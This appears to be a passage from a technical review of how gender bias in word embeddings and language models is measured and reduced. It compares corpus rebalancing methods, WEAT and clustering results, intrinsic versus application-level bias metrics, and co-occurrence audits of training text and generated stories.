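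If the score changes, the edited text was a cause, but there may be others. *Rewriting History* makes this point about language models by editing pretraining documents and retraining a model from a saved checkpoint. Swapping the pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped professions reduced the model's gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to. Some bias remained, so these co-occurrences were only part of the cause.

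### Ways to rebalance a corpus

| method | what it changes | what it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| equal sampling | the total number of male and female pronouns | which words appear with each gender |
| augmentation | adds a copy of the text with gendered words swapped | first names, unpaired words such as "pregnant", links between neutral words |
| substitution | swaps gendered words in about half of the documents | the same as augmentation |
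| substitution with names | also swaps first names | unpaired words, rare names, links between neutral words |

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced counterfactual augmentation in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, describing it as a causal intervention on the corpus. The method keeps the original text and adds a copy with the gendered words swapped, so a corpus containing "The woman cleaned the kitchen" also gets "The man cleaned the kitchen". A more careful version doesn't swap gendered words that refer to a named person, so that Elizabeth isn't called "he" or "king".

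This rule keeps the text grammatical but leaves much of the bias in place. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the example of a passage about Tom, a "successful and powerful executive". Both copies of the passage keep "he" because it refers to Tom. They argue that this strengthens the link between "he" and "executive". Duplication alone doesn't change PMI, but the link remains uncorrected.

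Duplication also distorts the text's statistics. For example, almost every word occurs an even number of times, and hardly any occurs just once. Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore proposed substitution, which swaps all the gendered words in each document with a probability of 0.5. However, this balances the corpus only approximately. If an occupation appears in four articles, all about women, there is a one in eight chance that substitution swaps all four or none, leaving the occupation with only one gender.

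They also added name swapping. They took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender from US Social Security records and paired them by how common and how gender-specific they were. If "John" were paired with "Taylor", which both women and men use, many swaps would not change the apparent gender. If "James" were paired with the much rarer "Sybil", "Sybil" would appear mostly in contexts that used to contain "James" and become a new marker of male contexts. A program that recognises names keeps "rose" and "mark" from being swapped when they are ordinary words.

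### Equal numbers of pronouns

Equal sampling is the weakest of these methods. The GAP corpus consists of Wikipedia passages that its compilers sampled to contain as many female pronouns as male ones. Chaloner and Maldonado (2019), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, trained FastText vectors on it and ran five WEAT tests for gender:

| test | effect size | p-value | test words missing from the corpus |
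|---|---|---|---|
| career and family | 1.44 | 0.0015 | 2 of 16 |
| mathematics and arts | 1.04 | 0.096 | 7 of 16 |
| science and arts | 0.71 | 0.14 | 5 of 16 |
| intelligence and appearance | −0.64 | 0.999 | 39 of 50 |
| strength and weakness | 0.77 | 0.0018 | 16 of 30 |

Career words were still closer to male words, and family words to female ones. This can happen even when the totals are equal, because a corpus can use "he" 1,000 times, mostly near "office", and "she" 1,000 times, mostly near "wedding".

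The other results are less informative. The vocabulary had only 7,400 words and included just two of the eight mathematics words, so the test could easily have missed a bias. The result for strength and weakness is also doubtful, because with only 14 words left, an effect size of 0.77 would normally have a p-value of about 0.09. Chaloner and Maldonado also had no unbalanced corpus of the same size for comparison, so their results can't show whether equal sampling reduced the bias at all.

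### Occupations after augmentation

Rekabsaz and colleagues compared vectors before and after rebalancing. They swapped the gendered words in every sentence of Wikipedia, added a random half of the new sentences to the corpus, and then added the rest. They trained skip-gram at each stage and scored occupations by cosine and by their direct measure, which uses only the columns for seed words.

They followed ten randomly chosen occupations, five that had leaned female and five that had leaned male. With all the swapped sentences added, all ten counted as unbiased on both measures. The standard was fairly lenient, though, because a word counted as unbiased if its lean was smaller than the vocabulary average, which was 0.036 by cosine and 0.051 by the direct measure.

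The size of each step is more convincing. Across the neutral occupations, the cosine score changed by an average of 0.037 in the first step and 0.012 in the second, and the direct score changed by 0.044 and 0.016. About three quarters of the change in each score therefore came from the first half of the new sentences.

A simple calculation gives a similar result. Suppose that "she" and "he" are equally common and an occupation appears 80 times with "she" and 20 times with "he". Adding half of the swapped sentences changes these counts to 90 and 60, and adding the rest makes them 100 and 100. The natural logarithm of the she-to-he ratio falls from 1.39 to 0.41 and then to 0, so 71% of the fall comes in the first step. An auditor can use partial edits as an extra check, because a score that responds to the suspected cause should move by roughly the predicted amount.

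### Indirect stereotypes after substitution

George and colleagues tested in 2023 whether rebalancing also removes links between neutral words. They trained GloVe ten times on the original web corpus, ten times after substitution and ten times with a correction of their own. For the indirect tests, they used adjectives that people associate with women, such as "sentimental" and "fussy", or with men, such as "handsome" and "forceful". They compared these with professions, such as "nurse" and "plumber", and with the usual mathematics, science and arts words. These are the median effect sizes:

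| test | original | substitution | their correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics and arts, gendered words | 0.90 | −0.73 | 0.20 |
| science and arts, gendered words | 0.89 | −0.62 | 0.24 |
| career and home, first names | 1.77 | 1.60 | 1.71 |
| professions, adjectives | 1.14 | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| mathematics and arts, adjectives | 1.31 | 1.38 | 1.14 |
| science and arts, adjectives | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.15 |

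Substitution overcorrected the first two direct biases. In all ten embeddings, mathematics and science ended up closer to female words than the arts did. A perfectly gender-symmetric corpus should give an average near zero, so the swaps must have left some imbalance. This imbalance could have come from chance in which documents were swapped, and all ten embeddings would share it if they were trained on the same substituted text.

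The effect size may also exaggerate the reversal, because it can be large even when the cosines hardly differ. George and colleagues' RIPA scores, which measure single words, did shift in the same direction. Before substitution, six of the seven science words had a male median, and afterwards all seven had a female one. But the scores varied much more than the medians moved. For "physics" after substitution, they ranged from 0.36 male to 0.53 female across embeddings and word pairs.

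The indirect stereotypes hardly changed. The fall from 1.14 to 1.03 for professions is small compared with the variation between training runs, as the ten original embeddings ranged from 0.93 to 1.26. The rise from 1.31 to 1.38 for mathematics and arts is also within the original embeddings' range for that measure, so it isn't evidence that substitution made that stereotype worse.

Their own correction, Biased Indirect Relationship Modification (BIRM), adjusts the co-occurrence counts to what they would be if each word's contexts had the same gender mix as the whole corpus. BIRM scores every word in the vocabulary by how much more often it appears near eight female seed words than near eight male ones. It then adds up the scores of the words around each co-occurring pair to label that context female, male or neither.

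With BIRM, the median for professions and adjectives fell to 0.81, and the ten embeddings ranged from 0.66 to 1.02, barely overlapping the original range. On the other two indirect tests, the ranges overlapped heavily. The vectors lost little quality on standard tests of word meaning.

The artificial corpus with 32,000 added sentences is a cleaner test because the right answer is known. Each made-up female noun appeared 1,200 times with "she" and 400 times with "he". A female adjective appeared in 90 of the "she" mentions (7.5%) and 10 of the "he" mentions (2.5%), while a male adjective appeared in 30 of each (2.5% and 7.5%). The noun therefore appeared 100 times with the female adjective and 60 times with the male one. If the two genders get equal weight, both adjectives have a rate of 5%, so a perfect correction would remove this difference.

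In practice, BIRM lowered the median effect between the nouns and adjectives from 1.998 to 1.41. Both also kept some of their links with gendered words (0.83 for the nouns and 0.91 for the adjectives), which could help keep them linked to each other. George and colleagues didn't try substitution on these sentences, but it would have left the 100 and 60 unchanged.

These results are compatible with those of Rekabsaz and colleagues, who measured only how occupations relate to gendered words. Their cosine score reflects shared contexts, but it still compares an occupation with words such as "she" and "he". Swapping gendered words balances that comparison but not the links between neutral words, so an occupation can be equally close to "she" and "he" and still be close to other words that share its stereotype.

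### Do stereotyped words still group together?

A broader test checks for any remaining grouping by gender, without choosing particular stereotypes to test. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) applied it to two debiased embeddings in *Lipstick on a Pig*. One was Bolukbasi's, with the gender direction removed from neutral words after training. The other was a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender information in one coordinate of each vector, which users can then drop.

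Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 neutral words that leaned most female before debiasing and the 500 that leaned most male, then clustered their vectors into two groups without using gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words to predict the original lean of 4,000 others. Finally, they correlated each word's original lean with the share of male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours.

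| | Bolukbasi, before | after | gender-neutral GloVe, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| correlation with neighbours | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Random guessing would score about 50% in the first two rows. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg argue that these associations matter more in practice than a link to "she". A system that screens résumés could learn to favour men based on stereotyped words, even if it had no access to candidates' gender.

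However, some of this grouping would exist without any stereotypes. The most female words on their lists included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the male ones included "rookie", "teammates" and "training camp". Words about sport should be near each other whoever plays it. George and colleagues object that nobody knows how spread out such words ought to be. Hall Maudslay and colleagues note that "engineer" and "car" may each be tied to men, but are also related because engineers work on cars. High accuracy therefore shows that a word's original lean is still predictable from its vector, but ordinary meaning may be part of the reason.

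### Retraining with names swapped

Neither of Gonen and Goldberg's embeddings came from a rebalanced corpus. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested rebalancing in the same year, using word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia and on Gigaword, a collection of news articles. The table gives WEAT effect sizes for direct bias. The column for substitution without names uses the rule that leaves words about named people unchanged.

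| | original | augmentation | substitution without names | substitution with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword, mathematics and arts | 1.32 | 0.67 | 0.96 | −0.19 |
| Gigaword, science and arts | 1.50 | 1.05 | 1.31 | 0.48 |
| Gigaword, career and family | 1.74 | 1.79 | 1.78 | 1.45 |
| Wikipedia, mathematics and arts | 1.64 | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| Wikipedia, science and arts | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.37 |
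| Wikipedia, career and family | 1.88 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.65 |

Swapping names helped in every row. Plain augmentation did surprisingly little on Wikipedia, even though Rekabsaz and colleagues found that it made occupations neutral there. The results may differ because Rekabsaz and colleagues looked at the size of each word's lean, while the WEAT effect size can stay high after every lean has shrunk. Some imbalance must have remained for WEAT to measure, perhaps because "her" corresponds to both "his" and "him" and so can't be swapped one for one.

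For indirect bias, the team repeated the clustering test and measured purity, which is how well the clusters matched gender on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the versions that swapped names reduced purity substantially. Substitution with names lowered it by 58% on Gigaword and 39% on Wikipedia. The longer word list doesn't explain these reductions, because Bolukbasi's method with the same 5,000 names lowered purity by only 11% on Gigaword and 1% on Wikipedia. But much of the pattern remained, since a classifier could still recover the original lean of 88.9% of the words on Wikipedia.

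*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) found a weaker effect of the same kind in contextual vectors. Masking stereotypically male and female names reduced the clustering of professions slightly more than removing gendered words did, but neither eliminated it.

The purity figures may be less reliable than they look. Hargrave, in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Word Embeddings using Explicit Gender Free Corpus*, used the same procedure, which flattens the vectors to two dimensions before clustering them. Changing only the order of the words fed into the flattening step moved the purity for one corpus from 0.26 to 0.79. The classifier doesn't use that step, and it also favoured substitution with names, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the percentages.

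Hargrave's own method goes further than swapping. It replaces both "he" and "she" with a single token before training, does the same for 76 other pairs, and replaces 7,082 first names with one shared token. This guarantees that neutral words have no direct bias between the paired words. On five corpora drawn from Wikipedia, a classifier trained as in Gonen and Goldberg's test still predicted the words' original lean with 98% to 99% accuracy.

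Clustering gave a different impression, because its match with gender fell to about 70% on three of the corpora, though it stayed near 99% on the other two. This improvement came mainly from naval vocabulary. Writers call a ship "she", so words such as "torpedoed" and "drydock" were among the most female in those three corpora. Without the pronouns, the ship words formed their own cluster, and the other female words joined the male ones.

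With the pronouns and common names gone, the remaining predictable lean must have come from other words. Some of these, such as "ovarian", reveal gender without belonging to a pair. Others may be ordinary words shared by stereotyped terms or by terms on the same topic. The classifier can't distinguish these cases, so a test of named stereotypes, like George and colleagues', is a useful addition.

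The evidence on whether swapping names removes indirect bias is mixed, partly because the tests differ. George and colleagues don't state whether their substitution included names. Their career and home score, which depends on names, fell from 1.77 to 1.60. That drop looks more like the results with names swapped than those without. If they swapped names, stereotypes such as the one linking adjectives to professions remained after the same treatment that reduced clustering.

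### Retraining language models

Retraining takes much more compute for language models. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) reduced the compute needed by using a small relative of BERT that trains on about 100 million words. One run takes about 30 hours of GPU time, compared with over 500 for BERT. To check that the small model was a fair stand-in for BERT, the researchers applied several debiasing methods to both models after pretraining. The resulting shifts in bias and performance had a correlation of 0.98 between the two models.

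They then added gender-swapped sentences to the small model's corpus, which made it 59% larger, and trained the model from scratch. Its bias, measured by how often it preferred stereotyped sentences to their opposites, no longer grew during training the way it had with the original corpus. Adding the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences instead, as a control, reduced the bias only slightly. The control lowered performance as much as the gender-swapped corpus did, so the loss came from repeating text and not from swapping gender.

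### Reading the results

The most useful comparison is between the edited corpus and the control, with the range over repeated training runs beside each median.

| result, compared with the control | likely meaning | next step |
|---|---|---|
| direct and indirect bias both fall | the edited text contributed to both | try a partial edit and see whether the fall is proportionate |
| direct bias falls, indirect bias stays | neutral words still share a stereotype or a topic | test named stereotypes, then correct the counts between neutral words |
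| direct bias stays | the explanation is wrong, or the edit missed names or unpaired words | recount, then look at the raw cosine differences |
| direct bias reverses | the swaps left an imbalance, or tiny differences look large | repeat the random swaps and report the size of the lean |
| the control changes just as much | duplication or a change in word frequency is responsible | use substitution, or match the frequencies |

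If balancing "tall" halves the male lean of "building" and the control leaves the lean unchanged, the path through "tall" explains about half of it. If the lean disappears but "building" stays close to "engineer", the test has not failed, because engineers design buildings and the two words should be neighbours even in a corpus with no gender bias.

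## Whether measured associations predict what systems do

Retraining on an edited corpus can show why a vector leans towards one gender, but it can't show whether a product built on the vectors will treat women and men differently. Finding out takes both an intrinsic score, such as WEAT, which uses only the vectors, and an extrinsic score, which compares a system's results on a task across groups. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, give the example of a program that filters job applications. The harm is clear if the program overlooks more qualified women than qualified men, but it isn't clear that anyone is worse off when men's names are closer to "career" than women's names are.

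### Embedding scores and biased applications

Research on debiasing relied on the assumption that a lower intrinsic score would make applications fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no study that had confirmed this, so they tested it:

1. Train word2vec or fastText vectors and calculate their WEAT effect size.
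2. Train a system that uses these vectors, and measure the gap between groups in precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and in recall (the share of true cases it finds).
3. Make the vectors more or less biased, and repeat both measurements.
4. Calculate the correlation between WEAT and each gap.

They changed the bias in two ways. One was to remove, before training, some of the sentences that fitted a stereotype or some that went against it. The other was to move the finished vectors, for example by pushing "she" away from "housekeeper".

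One task was coreference resolution, which here means working out whom a pronoun refers to. The test was WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations from *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018). An example is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." With "she", the sentence goes against the stereotype, and a system passes if it is equally accurate on both kinds. The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. These were the overall correlations:

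| task | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| pronouns, English | moderate, positive | none |
| hate speech by gender, English | none | none |
| hate speech by gender, Spanish | none | negative for precision |
| hate speech against migrants, Spanish | negative for precision | none |

The table summarises 32 combinations of WEAT test, task, algorithm and gap. Only the pronoun task with word2vec gave the positive correlation that debiasing researchers had assumed.

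For English hate speech detection, the direction of the relationship between WEAT and the recall gap depended on how the team changed the bias in the embeddings. The two measures rose and fell together when the team adjusted the finished vectors, but moved in opposite directions when the team edited the training text. The embedding algorithm also affected the gap in precision. Before any changes, the fastText system's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women, while the word2vec system's was 4 points lower.

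In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) objected that the two kinds of score often measured different biases. For example, one WEAT test compared mathematics with the arts, while WinoBias is about jobs. They repeated the experiment with word lists taken from each task's own data. WEAT then had a moderate to high correlation with bias on WinoBias, but still had little or no correlation with bias in hate-speech detection.

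A matched score can therefore help someone choose between two sets of vectors for a pronoun system. It can't show that either set is fair, because a WEAT score of zero still coincided with a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. For hate speech, some of the bias may come from the labels on the detector's training tweets. People often mistake African American English for hateful language, and a score calculated from the vectors doesn't measure mistakes in the labels.

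Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider WEAT a good way to describe bias in human texts, but they object to using it to measure a model's bias.

### How the test data changes the answer

Orgad and Belinkov also prefer to test applications, but they showed that the correlation between intrinsic scores and bias in applications depends heavily on the choice of data. They tested versions of RoBERTa, a contextual model, that predicted people's occupations from short biographies. Their intrinsic score measured how easily a second classifier could extract gender from the model's internal vectors. On the same biographies, this score was strongly related to one measure of bias in the predictions (r² = 0.567). When they calculated it on WinoBias sentences instead, the relationship almost disappeared (r² = 0.025). A missing correlation may therefore mean only that the researchers measured the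 two scores on different kinds of text.

Extrinsic scores can also depend heavily on the test set. For each occupation, Orgad and Belinkov measured the gap in a classifier's precision between women and men, then correlated these gaps with the share of women in the training data. For the same classifier, the correlation was 0.71 on the original test set and −0.89 on a smaller version with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation.

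For example, suppose a classifier recognises 90% of female nurses and 80% of male nurses. It also mislabels 2% of 10,000 other women and 1% of 10,000 other men as nurses.

| nurses in the test set | precision for women | precision for men |
|---|---|---|
| 900 women, 100 men | 810/1,010 = 0.80 | 80/180 = 0.44 |
| 500 women, 500 men | 450/650 = 0.69 | 400/500 = 0.80 |

The classifier behaves the same way in both rows, but the direction of the gap depends on how many male nurses there are. Recall is 90% for women and 80% for men in both rows, so its gap stays the same. In the real experiment, the correlation for recall barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.75.

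Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets and several measures of bias. Results on the unbalanced set are also worth reporting if it resembles the people the system will deal with. In their review of 36 papers, mostly on reducing bias, a third reported only intrinsic scores.

### Stereotypes without gender words

WinoBias needs "he" or "she" in every sentence, so it can't test a link between two neutral words, such as "handsome" and "engineer". *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) uses sentences with no gendered words, such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful." "They" always refers to the second person mentioned. This sentence fits a stereotype because people associate both nursing and beauty with women. Swapping "doctor" and "nurse" makes it go against the stereotype. The test set has 4,096 sentences of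 each kind.

The coreference system that Dawkins tested used both GloVe and contextual vectors. It was right on 64.2% of the stereotypical sentences and 46.8% of those that went against the stereotype, a gap of 17.4 points. Dawkins then replaced the GloVe vectors with debiased ones and, separately, added gender-swapped sentences to the system's training text. The table shows the gaps in percentage points, where a negative number means the system did better on sentences that went against the stereotype.

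| GloVe vectors | WinoBias | SoWinoBias | WinoBias, swapped text added | SoWinoBias, swapped text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 29.0 | 17.4 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Bolukbasi's debiasing | 7.4 | 14.3 | 2.1 | 27.0 |
| gender-neutral GloVe | 2.3 | 18.3 | −7.0 | 2.4 |
| RAN | 19.6 | 10.2 | −3.7 | 10.0 |
| INLP | 10.0 | 22.4 | 7.1 | 8.3 |

RAN pushes apart neutral words that are close only because of gender. INLP repeatedly removes directions from which a linear classifier could predict gender. Both are meant to reduce indirect bias, but only RAN reduced the SoWinoBias gap when used alone.

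The associations measured in the vectors predicted these results poorly, and lowering them was neither sufficient nor necessary for reducing the system's bias. INLP cut the association between female-stereotyped adjectives and female-dominated jobs from 0.064 to 0.017, yet the system's gap grew. Gender-neutral GloVe left the association at 0.066, but the gap fell to 2.4 points after Dawkins added the swapped text.

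The test suggests that indirect stereotypes reach a working system, but all its adjectives are stereotypically female, so a system that tends to link "they" with jobs like nursing, whatever the adjective, would get the same result. Adding adjectives such as "forceful" would settle this, because a stereotype should then favour the male-dominated job. The system also averaged only 55.5% on a choice between two people, so it made little use of the sentences' meaning and relied mostly on word associations. Dawkins reports only one figure per system, and the jump from 14.3 to 27.0 after adding balanced text suggests that repeated training runs might vary a lot.

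### Language models on neutral sentences

Belem and colleagues found in 2024 that language models usually prefer one pronoun even in sentences whose words all have count-based scores close to zero. Filtering out the other sentences made little difference. The strictest limit on scores removed 74% of the WinoBias sentences they used, but no model's share of neutral answers changed by more than about six percentage points.

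The table shows the direction of each model's preferences as the percentage of sentences where it favoured the female version minus the percentage where it favoured the male one. The new sentences are short ones that ChatGPT wrote around words with balanced counts.

| model | new sentences | filtered WinoBias |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | +48 | −72 |
| Pythia 12B | +21 | −55 |
| Llama-2 70B | −27 | −65 |
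| OPT 6.7B | −51 | −62 |

The greater frequency of "he" cannot alone explain these results, because it would make every model lean male on both sets, and OLMo and Pythia lean female on the new sentences. Pythia and OPT lean in opposite directions on those sentences, although Pythia was trained on the Pile, the corpus behind the word scores, and OPT's training text included part of it. An auditor who had only the Pile's counts could not have predicted both results.

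The filter may have missed some gendered associations. It checks each word separately, so weak associations can add up. Four words that are each 1.3 times as likely near "she" as near "he" would all pass. If their effects multiplied, the sentence would favour "she" by almost three to one, above the limit of 1.65 for a neutral answer. The filter also uses only direct co-occurrence, so a word can pass even if it shares most of its contexts with "she". However, six people who checked samples of the new sentences rated 97% of them as neutral on average. Belem and colleagues also looked for hidden patterns in the sentences and found none that explained the preferences.

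### From counts to a model's internal vectors

Counts are better at predicting how a language model represents facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation they used eight examples to fit a single linear formula that turns the model's internal vector for the subject into its vector for the answer:

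answer ≈ W · subject + b

They then used the formula to edit a subject's vector and checked whether the model's answer changed as intended, for example from trumpet to guitar as the instrument Miles Davis played. The success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subjects and answers appeared together in the training text, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for that of the answers alone. The formula worked almost perfectly once the pairs in a relation co-occurred about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B and about 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B.

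These results concern facts, such as the capital of France, rather than stereotypes. An occupation like nursing has no single correct gender. Merullo and colleagues left such relations for future work, noting that "pilot" doesn't map to "man" the way "France" maps to "Paris". A bias score also depends on the difference between two counts. If "nurse" appears 50,000 times with "she" and 20,000 times with "he", both counts are far above the threshold, so an auditor can't use the threshold to predict which pronoun the model is more likely to produce.

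*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether gender in a model's internal vectors predicts biased decisions. The researchers found a gender direction in four open language models, using a method based on Bolukbasi's, and measured where 470 first names lay along it. They then inserted each name into the same 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations and prompted the models to name the person's job. In Llama-3.1-8B, the more feminine the name, the more often the model correctly identified dietitians (a correlation of 0.68) and the less often pastors (−0.55).

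For each job, they also correlated the names' positions on the gender direction with the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Across the 28 jobs, this internal measure correlated with the behavioural one at 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral-7B. With so few jobs, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 0.31 to 0.80 for Llama and 0.54 to 0.88 for Mistral-7B. The internal measure missed some biased jobs, including "nurse" and "journalist", and wrongly flagged others, including "physician" and "accountant".

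Even these correlations probably overstate how well the internal measure predicts behavior, because it includes the model's answer probabilities from the same task. A score calculated from the vectors alone would contain less information. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (August 2026) reports a similarly negative result. Its review of earlier work notes that researchers increasingly treat "bias" as a family of measurements that depend on context.

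### When the sentence contradicts the stereotype

Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, tested whether a sentence such as "She is a plumber" gives "plumber" a female-leaning vector in a contextual model, a BERT model that they trained from scratch on Dutch books. They used a linear classifier to find a gender direction and checked which side of it each job title fell on. The side matched the gender of the sentence's subject in 82.5% of stereotypical sentences but in only 43.7% of the others.

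Many Dutch job titles have a female form with a suffix and an unmarked form for anyone. When a woman had a male-dominated job and the title was unmarked, the vector fell on the female side only 9% of the time. With the suffix, it did so 83% of the time. Rearranging the figures for unmarked titles shows how little the subject mattered:

| job | on the male side, male subject | on the male side, female subject |
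|---|---|---|
| mostly men | 93% | 91% |
| mostly women | 40% | 40% |

Changing "man" to "woman" in the sentence hardly affected whether the job title fell on the male or female side. These percentages wouldn't show whether a vector moved towards the female side without crossing the line. The training text was tiny by current standards, at about 26 million words, so a larger model might make better use of the subject of the sentence. Klein and colleagues measured only the vectors and didn't test whether the model would make mistakes on a task.

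### Bias in stories

Large commercial models now do very well on older bias tests. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 99.7% on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, asked 23 models to write short stories instead. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and left the model to choose the rest. The team collected about 650,000 stories in ten languages, used three language models to extract the characters' attributes, and looked for pairs that occurred together unusually often. Their measure was the lift:

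lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

If 6% of all characters work in finance but 15% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 15% divided by 6%, or 2.5. The logarithm of the lift is pointwise mutual information (PMI), so this is an audit of co-occurrence in the text models generate. The team kept statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2, and 247 people in the UK rated how harmful each pair was.

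Every model produced between 20 and 45 associations that the raters considered harmful, along with about 200 harmless ones. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters with financial professions. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. About half of a typical model's harmful associations appeared in at most two languages, so an audit in English alone would miss many of them.

A multiple-choice test can't detect this kind of bias because it appears only across many stories. One story about a Jewish banker is unremarkable, but the pattern becomes a stereotype when a model repeats it too often. The lift compares characters with other characters, not with real people, so it doesn't show whether a model exaggerates a real difference. Le Jeune and colleagues suspect that the associations come from shared training data, since many recur in models from different companies, but they didn't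 examine any training text.

### What training counts can support

An audit of a language model's training text can support a claim about that text. Claims about the model or a product need other evidence:

| claim | evidence needed |
|---|---|
| the text links nurses with women | counts, corrected for base rates, with an interval |
| the model links nurses with women | many outputs from the model, with the person's gender left open |
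| the text caused the model's bias | retraining after an edit to the text, with a control |
| a hiring tool built on the model disadvantages women | the tool's decisions on the same applications with only the names and pronouns changed |

Balanced co-occurrence counts don't prove that a model is unbiased either, because they leave out shared contexts and because fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour later, as it did with OLMo 3's stories. Few companies publish all of their training and fine-tuning data, so auditors of commercial models usually have to start with the outputs.

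When the training data is public, auditors can use counts to decide what to test. An auditor could calculate PMI between jobs and genders in the training text, then the lift for the same pairs in a few thousand of the model's stories. If "plumber" is associated with men in both, the training text is a plausible cause, and retraining on edited text could test that. If the association appears only in the stories, the fine-tuning data is a better place to look.
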